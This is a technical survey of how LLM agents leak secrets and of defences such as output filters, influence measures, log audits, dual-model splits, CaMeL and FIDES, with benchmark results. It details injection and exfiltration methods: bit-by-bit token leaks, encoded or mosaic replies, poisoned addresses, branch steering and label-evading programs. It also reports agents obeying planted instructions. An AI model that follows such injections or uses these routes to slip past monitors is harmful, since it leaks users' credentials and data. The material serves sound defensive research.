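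A tester who has the model's weights can calculate both probabilities directly instead of sampling. This reveals the difference immediately, but only for that pair of secrets and that prompt. The tester cannot check every case, because there are about 2^178 possible GitHub tokens and, if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments, 10^500 possible emails of 100 fragments.

The difference can also be much larger on a prompt that nobody has tested. The false Anna could ask the assistant to begin with "Hello" if the token's first character is in the first half of the alphabet and with "Hi" otherwise. If the model obeys, the probability of "Hello" is close to 1 for half the possible tokens and close to 0 for the rest, so a single reply reveals one bit of information about the token. Tests on ordinary emails don't detect this, and tests on hostile emails cover only the attacks that someone thought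 of.

Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. If a model always picks the likeliest word and there are only two candidates, a secret that raises the probability of one from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the reply from one word to the other.

A proof could cover every prompt, as proofs about ordinary programs cover every input. But when the secret is in the context, noninterference, which requires that the secret have no effect on the output, is almost certainly false and therefore unprovable. A weaker guarantee, that the secret's influence is always small, would have to hold even for the false Anna's email, and a model that follows instructions well is capable of doing exactly what she asks.

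### Why output filters fall short

A designer might instead leave the model unchanged and filter its output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter can't guarantee secrecy if it judges the output by its meaning.

One argument starts from the premise that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version that the recipient can decode is forbidden too. Suppose a filter permits "The meeting is at noon" and forbids "The takeover bid is $40 a share". An attacker can tell the model to write the first sentence in place of the second. The filter has no access to this code, so to be safe it must block the harmless sentence too. An attacker can pair any permitted text with a forbidden one in this way, so a filter that meets the premise must permit everything or nothing.

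The argument assumes that the model can apply any encoding the attacker describes. Glukhov and colleagues admitted that the models of 2023 often made mistakes at this, but expected tools such as code interpreters to help. Many agents can now run code, so the assumption has become more realistic. The argument also assumes that the filter examines only the output. The strict result doesn't cover a filter that reads the whole context and so might find the attacker's instructions. Such a filter would still have to work out what the instructions do, and no general method can do that for every program.

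An access token is easier to check for than a takeover bid because it is a fixed string. A program with a copy of the token can search every outgoing message for it and guarantee that none contains it verbatim, without having to judge what the messages mean. This would stop an assistant from accidentally pasting the token into a bug report. The program can also look for common ways of disguising the token.

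But that guarantee covers only the string, not the information in it. An attacker can ask for a list of cities whose first letters spell out the credential, or for a story whose sentences begin with its characters. The checker can look for only a finite list of disguises, and attackers can keep inventing new ones, as the teams in the SaTML contest did.

An attacker can also split the secret across separate chats, requesting harmless pieces and combining them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a *mosaic prompt*. In one of their examples, an attacker could request an ordinary email, a logging function and a function that sends files, then combine them into a program that secretly records keystrokes.

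They note that this works only if the attacker knows how to combine the pieces. Getting single letters from a model is useless to someone who doesn't know what to spell. This limit doesn't protect a token, because the attacker knows that its characters go in order and can use a fact like "the seventh character is q". A filter could block any message that contains five consecutive characters of the token, but the attacker could ask for one character at a time. If the filter blocked every character that appears in the token, the assistant could hardly write at all.

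Even a filter that permits only two replies, say "Done" and "Sorry", can let the token through. The attacker can let one reply stand for 1 and the other for 0, then ask for the token one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that only a filter with a single permitted reply is safe from this attack.

Still, a short list of permitted replies limits how fast a secret can leak. If there are k permitted replies, each reply reveals at most log₂ k bits. With four permitted replies, each reveals at most 2 bits, so an attacker needs at least 89 replies to receive all 178 bits of a token. A designer who also limits the number of replies can cap the total leak without understanding the model, though this does little to protect a one-bit secret such as a yes-or-no diagnosis.

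### Dropping the documents that don't matter

Since neither tests nor filters provide the guarantee, several groups have tried to make information-flow tracking more precise. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) look for documents the model did not need to produce its output.

Their system first lets the model answer using everything in the context. It then tries a less strict label, keeps only the documents which that label permits, and calculates how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from those alone. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer whose n fragments have probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

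(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A higher perplexity means a less likely answer. If leaving out the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, the system treats them as unnecessary. It then discards the original answer, has the model write a new one from the remaining documents, and releases the new answer with the less strict label.

For the email assistant, the system would try the label {user, Anna, Ben}, which excludes Carla's message. The bug report is nearly as likely without that message, so the model writes the report again without the message, and the assistant can file the new report.

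Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, which gave about 16,000 possible labels. The system found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for only 13%.

In a test on news articles, the label could be relaxed for 647 of 3,465 questions. The system relaxed it for 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. It did better on a small set of agent conversations, relaxing the label in 17 or 19 of the 20 possible cases, depending on the model.

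This design's best feature is that its mistakes don't put forbidden text into the answer. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model relaxed a label on the news articles, it had dropped a document that the answer needed. The new answer may be worse, but it can't quote a document that the model didn't have when writing it. This holds even if the documents contain prompt injections.

The choice of label can still leak information, because it depends on all the documents. Suppose someone asks whether a patient has a certain illness, and the system may publish only answers based on public documents. According to a public document, the patient doesn't have the illness. If the secret medical record agrees, the public document is enough to support the answer "no", and the system publishes it. If the record shows that the patient has the illness, the model answers "yes". That answer is very unlikely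 given the public document alone, so it keeps the label "secret" and the system publishes nothing. Anyone who knows how the system works can then infer that the patient has the illness.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Štorek and colleagues try to measure how much each passage influences the output. In their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), they consider a small random change U to the embeddings of one passage, such as Carla's message. They measure the passage's influence by the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much seeing the model's next fragment Y reduces uncertainty about U on average. It is zero if the change has no effect on the output.

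Calculating this exactly would take far too long for a large model, so GIF uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each number in the model's final internal state changes as each number in the embeddings changes. If J is the Jacobian, the bound is

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here W converts the internal state into a score for each possible next fragment, and F translates changes in these scores into changes in the probabilities. Id is the identity matrix, and τ is the variance of the random change. The determinant combines the effects of changing the embeddings in every direction. The error term o(τ) becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero. Štorek and colleagues proved the bound and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

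In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted text, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to everything else. A security program could use these figures to reject the recommendation.

Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF's scores separate runs in which an agent broke a rule from runs in which it didn't. They report the chance that a random bad run scores higher than a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For prompt injection, the averages across six models were 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark and how many fragments they examined. For leaks of private information, which matter more here, they were only 0.64 to 0.75.

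A more basic limit is that the proof covers only tiny changes to the embeddings. Replacing one PIN with another is a larger change, so the bound doesn't apply.

Xu and colleagues found a related weakness. They proved that GIF's measure of influence can't exceed 2(1 − p) times the squared size of a Jacobian, where p is the probability of the most likely next fragment. If p is 99.9%, the factor is 0.002. But p may be that high because of a secret. They constructed a small example in which the measured influence is less than one millionth, yet changing the input reverses the answer.

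This is the kind of leak an attacker wants, a clear yes or no that depends entirely on the secret. Xu and colleagues also tested GIF on the fifth of outputs the models were most confident about. The original version scored 0.49 to 0.65 on the same scale, and their improved version scored 0.63 to 0.75. So a low GIF score can't guarantee that a secret had no effect. Štorek and colleagues report that GIF gave a score of zero to a home address an agent had left out of a public post, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the address had no influence.

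Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. They set its threshold so that it misses about 1% of real flows on average. At that setting, it clears between 44% and 66% of the inputs that had no effect, and in a test on an agent it removed about half of the label creep.

The 1% figure holds only if new prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write prompts that don't. Misses also add up in ordinary use. If an agent makes 100 calls to the model with one real flow in each, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one flow is about 63%.

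### Searching the logs afterwards

NeuroTaint, from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), examines the logs of a finished run for signs that text from an untrusted or private source affected a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It does not try to block leaks.

NeuroTaint adds a unique string to the text from each source and checks whether that string appears in what the agent sent. If not, it looks for shared sequences of characters, then for passages with similar meanings. If it still finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document read on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

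Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information was supposed to flow from the source to the action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. Most of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory. Many of the false alarms came from outputs that were on the same topic as the source but didn't depend on it. The comparison with FIDES, Costa and colleagues' label-tracking agent, is hard to interpret because FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks.

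These are good results for an audit, but they were measured on a benchmark that the researchers wrote themselves. They also exclude attacks that use images or hide text in lookalike characters, so they give little idea of how NeuroTaint would perform against someone who encodes a token to avoid detection. Its last check relies on a language model's judgment of what the agent would have done, which may be wrong.

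NeuroTaint adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but an audit comes too late to prevent the leak. It is therefore more useful when the leaked secret is a token, which the owner can still revoke, than when it is a diagnosis.

### Leaks outside the text

All these methods examine what the model writes or which tools it calls. An observer who can't read any of that may still learn something from the size and timing of the traffic.

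Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the gaps between packets. If each piece travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can tell "yes" from "no" by the packet's size. Researchers showed in 2025 that packet sizes and timings were often enough to identify the topic of an encrypted conversation with a commercial model. Several providers responded by adding random padding, which disguises the sizes but not the timing.

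Timing can leak information even to someone with no access to the network. If an agent makes an extra tool call whenever a patient's record mentions an illness, those replies take longer, and anyone waiting for a reply can measure the delay.

Prompt caches create another timing leak. A provider may store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one can send a guess at how another's prompt begins and check whether the answer starts unusually fast. Tests published in 2025 found signs of such sharing at several providers.

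How much this reveals depends on how the cache compares prompts. If it matched them one character at a time, an attacker who knew everything before a token could find its 30 random characters in at most 30 × 62 = 1,860 guesses. Caches generally match longer blocks of text, which makes guessing a random token infeasible, but an attacker could still find out which of twenty form letters a company had sent to the model.

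Providers can close most of these channels with ordinary engineering, such as fixed packet sizes, fixed delays and a separate cache for each customer. These measures make the service somewhat slower and more expensive, but they work even if no one understands what happens inside the model.

### A secret the model never receives

The guarantee is easy to obtain if the model never receives the secret. Its output then depends only on the public input x, so P(s₁, x) and P(s₂, x) are the same for any two secrets. This holds for every prompt an attacker could write, and proving it doesn't require examining the weights.

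The secret must also be absent from the training data, because models can memorise text they were trained on. A key that someone published on GitHub may be in a model's weights. An owner can avoid this by creating a new key after training ends and keeping it out of any later training, including training on the agent's own logs.

The rest of the context must not depend on the secret either. Even a plain "access denied" from GitHub reveals that the token isn't valid, so strictly speaking, the guarantee covers only tokens that GitHub would treat the same way.

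The same approach works for documents. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a system that knows in advance who will receive the answer can retrieve only the documents those people may read. It then doesn't need to search for the influential documents, and the choice of label no longer depends on anything secret.

For an access token, this doesn't limit what the assistant can do, because the model never needs to read the token's characters. The mailbox is harder because the assistant has to find out which repository handles Anna's product, and the answer may be in a message that Anna isn't allowed to read.

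## Can splitting the agent into two models protect the secret?

To file Anna's bug, the email assistant may need a message that Anna isn't allowed to read, or one that a stranger wrote. Some model has to read that message, but a different model can choose the tool calls. Several designs divide the work this way.

### A planner and a reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the version that most later designs build on. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger may have written. An ordinary program between them, the controller, carries out the planner's tool calls and stores the results as variables, showing the planner only their names.

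Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that its name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The example comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, whose work Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes. Under the dual-model pattern, the task might run like this:

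| Step | The planner requests | The controller stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Find the notes of the last meeting | `$VAR1`, the notes |
| 2 | Ask the quarantined model which document Bob wanted, given `$VAR1` | `$VAR2`, the document's name |
| 3 | Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, given `$VAR1` | `$VAR3`, the address |
| 4 | Fetch the document named `$VAR2` | `$VAR4`, the document |
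| 5 | Email `$VAR4` to `$VAR3` | Nothing |

At each step, the controller replaces the names with their contents before it runs the tool or the quarantined model. It then sends the planner only a notice that the step has finished.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Its answer goes into a variable that the planner never reads. An injection in the notes therefore can't add a sixth step to the plan, even if both models are easy to trick.

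Willison allows one exception. The controller can show the planner an answer after checking that it comes from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". Longer answers are riskier. A later proposal would let a coding agent see function names of up to 30 characters from a stranger's documentation. Willison doubts this is safe, because an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files.

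The split can also reduce the number of parties that see the user's data. The planner has to be a capable model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, but it needs only the user's request. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer, as Willison points out. A password in the meeting notes would then never reach the provider, so someone who broke into the provider's servers couldn't copy it.

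The quarantined model can still put that password into a summary. If the summary includes an image whose web address contains the password, the user's computer sends the password to the image's host when it displays the summary. Willison therefore forbids links and images in any output that might mix private data with a stranger's text. He also warns that the summary could persuade the user to paste an encoded copy of the data into a website. He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the planner removes its protection.

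### The wrong address

Suppose an attacker can edit the meeting notes. He adds an instruction to report his own address as Bob's, and the quarantined model obeys. The controller then carries out step 5 as planned and sends him the document. He can also change the answer in step 2 and receive the payroll instead.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow from data flow. Splitting the agent into two models protects the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls, in what order and under what conditions, but not the data that goes into those calls.

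The attacker may not need an injection. If he replaces Bob's address in the notes with his own, a quarantined model that never follows planted instructions will still return the wrong address, and better training can't fix that.

The controller could require the answer to be an email address, but the attacker's address would pass that check. An address can also contain a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a machine-checked analysis of agent designs, assumes that the attacker can choose how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything the model receives. If the notes contain a GitHub token, the answer could be the token followed by "@" and the attacker's domain. The part before the "@" can have up to 64 characters, and the token has only 40. Emailing even a harmless document to that address would give the attacker the token.

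### A program whose values have labels

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request, before any model reads the notes. For Bob's document, it might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
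send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is in a restricted form of Python, run by a special interpreter that attaches metadata to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. In information-flow control, this metadata is called integrity and confidentiality labels. Because the quarantined model derived `address` from the notes, `address` inherits the notes' sources, including anyone who could have edited them.

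Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a check of the whole program before it runs, explains that a CaMeL policy is a short Python function. The function takes the proposed call, its arguments and their metadata, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment, and only the user and Bob may read this document. The interpreter sends the email if the quarantined model returns Bob's real address, but blocks the call if the model returns the attacker's address.

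A policy that checks only where the address came from could not distinguish the real address from the false one, because both come from the notes. It would have to refuse both or ask the user. Willison worries about asking the user, since people who have to approve many requests start approving all of them.

One tool can need both kinds of check. In a banking assistant that Garby and colleagues built on similar principles, the tool for sending money requires a trusted recipient. It also requires that the recipient be allowed to read the amount, date and subject line, so the subject line can't leak a secret to them.

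### What CaMeL means by a capability

In CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", the metadata on a value is called a *capability*. Unlike the operating-system capability that Hardy proposed, it doesn't give its holder any authority. It is more like a customs label, which an inspector reads before deciding whether a parcel may cross the border.

The difference matters most when a capability or its metadata is lost. A program that loses an operating-system capability can no longer open the file, which is inconvenient but safe. If the interpreter loses a value's metadata, it may treat a secret as public or a stranger's text as trusted. For example, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated text written in the program as trusted even after an untrusted value was inserted into it.

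Dongol uses the word in something closer to Hardy's sense, for an agent's right to use a particular tool, which a monitor can revoke.

### The assignment that never runs

Garby and colleagues also describe two ways in which CaMeL can leak a secret despite its labels. The first involves a program that emails an attacker if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, because the interpreter knows that the decision to send the email depends on the balance. But it doesn't block a program like this one:

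```
tmp = True; rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

This is a modern version of Fenton's program, and it works because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs. If the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the assignment to `rich`, which stays true and public, so the email goes out. If the balance is lower, no email goes out.

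A planner that has never read the attacker's text is unlikely to write these four lines, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a practical attack. But attackers can sometimes get more control over the program than the design appears to allow. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a matching tool call, so whoever wrote the file could use the planner's tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

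Garby and colleagues fix the leak with a rule called *no high upgrade*. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, a program may not change anything that is still public. In this example, the interpreter would stop at `tmp = False`.

Denning's older remedy, which analyses both branches in advance, might also work for CaMeL, since the interpreter has the whole program before running it. The interpreter would then mark `tmp` and `rich` as secret whichever branches ran, and block the email.

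### One bit per retry

CaMeL's tracker, like any that halts a program, can still reveal one bit when it does so. The second leak comes from repeating the run.

CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop. When a program fails, the loop starts another attempt, and information about the failure can influence the next program. The interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but the loop doesn't carry them over to the next.

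Suppose the secret is a key of 128 random bits. The first program attempts a forbidden action if the first bit is 1 and finishes normally if it is 0. Whether the policy blocked the program reveals the bit, and the loop stores that fact without a label. The next program does the same for the second bit. Someone who can keep choosing and restarting programs learns the whole key after about 128 runs, whereas guessing it would take about 2^127 attempts on average.

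To limit this leak, CaMeL censors the error messages it passes from one attempt to the next. Garby and colleagues note that this censoring has no formal guarantee.

They fix this by putting the loop inside the tracked program. On its own, this would make the agent nearly useless, because the labels from a failed attempt would carry over to the next program, and the policies would soon block everything. So their agent, Randori, first runs its draft programs on an invented bank account, where sending money does nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. Errors from these runs reveal nothing about the real account, so the planner can use them to revise its program. It then writes a final version, which runs once on the real data.

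The drawback is that Randori can't retry after a program fails on the real account. Its practice runs don't raise information-flow errors, so a program can pass all of them and then break a policy on the real account. If the user then restarts the task, they are retrying by hand, and each new run can reveal another bit of information.

### What the checks cost

Garby and colleagues compared the two agents on the banking section of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. They ran each of the section's 16 tasks three times without an attack, and also combined each task with nine attacks. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

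| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

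Turning on the checks nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. There were only 16 different tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop with both models.

The checks seem to have added little protection in the test, mostly because of the attacks it used. CaMeL stopped about 99% of them without the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the planner's program would never include, so the split alone should defeat it. The attacks also predate CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would target the values instead, as in the case of Bob's address, and the checks matter against attacks of that kind.

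Many of the lost tasks require using untrusted information in a sensitive action. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill in a file, the payee comes from the file, so the policy blocks the payment. Randori lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular value. Its policies are also somewhat looser than CaMeL's, so the comparison favors it.

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this freedom. The user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to pay whatever the file says. The same case came up in CaMeL's tests, and the CaMeL paper places it outside its threat model.

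*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a set of newly written attacks. Of these, 17.5% succeeded against an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses another model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. Many users would prefer PromptArmor for an agent that summarises newsletters, but probably not for one that can read their passwords.

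### Cheaper versions

CaMeL also uses a lot of computation. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defence for small models that doesn't rely on the model to write any part of it. Across 15 models, it used an average of 17,100 tokens (fragments of text) per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an agent with no defence. No attacks succeeded against CapLite, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL.

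CapLite completed about 29% of tasks under attack, roughly the same as CaMeL, so it doesn't solve the problem of lost tasks. Progent, another defence in the comparison, completed 40.6% but let 676 attacks through.

CaMeL fails some tasks for a simpler reason. The planner writes its program before any tool runs, so it needs a description of what each tool's reply will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents that talk to each other, found that the standard tests don't include this information. The researchers had to add it to every tool's description before the agents did reasonably well. A company would need to do this only once for each tool.

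An option with even less overhead is to keep the planned sequence of steps but take tools away once the agent has read a stranger's text. Dongol proves that this prevents injections from revealing anything the plan couldn't reveal, provided that each injection makes only a single tool call and the agent never gets the tools back. But if the agent loses its email tool only after reading a stranger's email, an injection can send out whatever was already in the agent's memory.

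This would suit an assistant that only summarises emails for its user, but it would be useless for Bob's document, because there the assistant has to send an email after reading the notes.

### Agents that operate a screen

Agents that work by looking at a screen and using the mouse and keyboard are harder to split, because they normally look at the screen before every action, and the screen may show a stranger's text. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a single program with a branch for everything the screen might show. The quarantined model looks at the screen and reports, for example, whether a cookie banner is visible and where the button is. The program then takes the matching branch.

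These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. About half of each program is fallback code that never runs. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as one without the split. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, where a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, the split agent completed 62 when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) when given one. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't normally try five times and keep the best result.

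The split also leaves the agent open to an attack called *branch steering*, in which an attacker chooses which branch the program takes without adding any action to it. Many of the programs start by closing any cookie banner, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

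CaMeL's policies are little help here, because an instruction like "click at this point" could do almost anything. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen. Some of their attacks got past both.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that lets the planner see part of the screen. The system starts with everything hidden and reveals only the regions that the site's operator controls, such as menus and buttons. On 160 hand-labeled screens, it revealed none of the passages where a stranger could have written freely, but it hid more than half of the trustworthy items.

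The planner must get a hidden value *endorsed* before using it. A component that hasn't seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and ordinary code compares the two. For Bob's address, the trusted source could be the user's contact book. An attacker who changes the address in the notes can make the comparison fail, but can't get their own address accepted. This fixes the weakness in the dual-model pattern for anyone in the contact book, although the assistant then hardly needs the address in the notes.

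Seip and colleagues tested this on 65 tasks in which the attacker's instruction posed as a necessary step. With Qwen3.8-27B, their agent completed 86.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.5% for the screen version of CaMeL and 95.4% for an unprotected agent. Attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 46.2% of the tasks, while no attack succeeded against either split design. But on a small set of ordinary tasks, their agent completed 30.6%, compared with 58.3% without protection, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it used 7.5 times as many tokens.

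A strong model may do as well without any split. Claude Opus 5, with its usual safeguards, completed all ten hard tasks that Seip and colleagues gave it and resisted the attacks in each. But with only ten tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two of the same ten tasks.

Seip and colleagues guarantee only integrity. Their agent won't accept an address for Bob from an attacker, but it doesn't track who may read which information, so it could still post confidential information publicly on Reddit.

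## What can be proved about agents that track labels?

CaMeL tracks labels but has no theorem about what the tracking guarantees, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. Formal guarantees do exist for FIDES, a label-tracking agent by Costa and colleagues, and for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues. The proofs cover the program around the language model, not the model itself.

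### How FIDES handles a tool result

FIDES keeps a single label for everything in the planner's context. The label starts as trusted and public, because the context contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks each field's label before the planner sees the field:

```
for each field of a tool result:
    if showing it would raise the context's label: store it, show only a name
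    otherwise: show it
for each tool call the planner requests:
    replace the names with the stored values and their labels
    if the policy forbids the call: block it
    otherwise: run it and label the result
```

A tool result's label is the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. Willison's dual-model pattern hides every result from the planner, but FIDES hides only those that would restrict what the planner can do next. FIDES's planner can still read a trustworthy timestamp, for example.

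The label on a call can differ from the labels on its arguments. The call's label reflects what the planner had read when it chose the call, while an argument that comes from a variable keeps its own label. A policy for sending messages can therefore require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted, yet let the message quote an untrusted web page.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can't finish this task without some information about the emails.

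| Step | The planner requests | FIDES's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read three emails | Stores the emails and shows their names |
| 2 | Ask the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, yes or no | Stores the answer |
| 3 | Inspect the answer | Shows "yes" and raises the context's label |
| 4 | Ask the isolated model for the date, time and participants | Stores the details |
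| 5 | Create an event from the stored details | Checks the policy and runs the tool |

If the planner had inspected the emails themselves in step 3, its context would have become untrusted, and FIDES would have blocked step 5. The isolated model has no tools, and in step 2 it can output only yes or no, because the software running it rules out every other output. A malicious email can still make it answer wrongly, and can also supply false details in step 4, so a stranger can put a fake meeting in the calendar.

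### What short answers add up to

FIDES allows step 5 because its labels can also include the format of an answer. The formats are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer through a choice from a list to free text. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction to forward the mailbox or the address to send it to, as free text can. A policy may therefore allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would block free text.

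The same exception can apply to secrets. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but ten answers can select one of 1,024 courses of action, and 178 can carry the random part of a GitHub token.

FIDES can't use its labels to count these bits, because joining a label with itself gives the same label. A context with 50 yes-or-no answers therefore has the same label as a context with one. A designer who wants to limit the number of bits has to add a counter. This should be easy, since the agent could keep a record of its past actions and apply policies to the whole record, as Costa and colleagues note.

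An attacker also needs the planner to ask the questions, and someone who can only write emails probably can't get it to ask 178 questions about a token. The risk is greater if the task itself is repetitive. If the user wants the assistant to answer a yes-or-no question about each of 500 emails, the senders get up to 500 bits of influence over what it does next, and one stranger may have sent many of the emails.

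Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a short answer was a harmless release the designer intended or a real leak. This exception is also untested. Costa and colleagues left the fixed formats out of their experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

### Different protection for integrity and secrecy

FIDES's integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The call's label covers everything the planner has read, so it also covers the decision to act. If a stranger rewrites the hidden emails, the agent's consequential actions stay the same. If the planner reads those emails, FIDES blocks all such actions from then on. Each yes-or-no answer accepted weakens this protection by one bit.

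Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying a secret but not from revealing it through its choice of actions. They consider noninterference, which would prevent both, too restrictive because an assistant that had searched the user's mailbox could never file a public bug report, whatever the report contained.

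Protecting integrity more strictly than secrecy is reasonable for most assistants. Outsiders can observe a large share of an assistant's actions, but only some of its actions can do serious harm. Blocking the harmful actions after the assistant has read a stranger's text therefore limits it much less than blocking the observable ones after it has read anything private.

In the formal definition, g is the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must contain the same public data. Because the definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, it doesn't cover cases where a different secret would have led to different calls.

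Read literally, the definition also seems to miss some direct copying, because it treats the planner's conversation as part of the program, not as data. If the planner reads a PIN and then writes it into a message, the PIN counts as fixed text that the agent would have sent whatever the stored data contained, so sending it satisfies the definition. FIDES would still label that message as secret, and its policy would block it. This looks like an error in the formalisation rather than a flaw in the agent, but it means that a proof of the property guarantees less than the tracker enforces.

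### What enforcement costs FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, which take place in four simulated environments. They compared it with a basic planner that tracks labels but hides nothing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without any attack, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
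| Basic planner, policy checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, policy checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average and the basic planner about 42%. The basic planner completed 84% without the checks, so hiding results recovered only a small part of the tasks that the checks prevented. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES's advantage grew from 8% to 16% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

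GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to query the isolated model. With o1 and the checks off, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic planner. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle variables better. But better models can't recover all of the lost performance, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to block.

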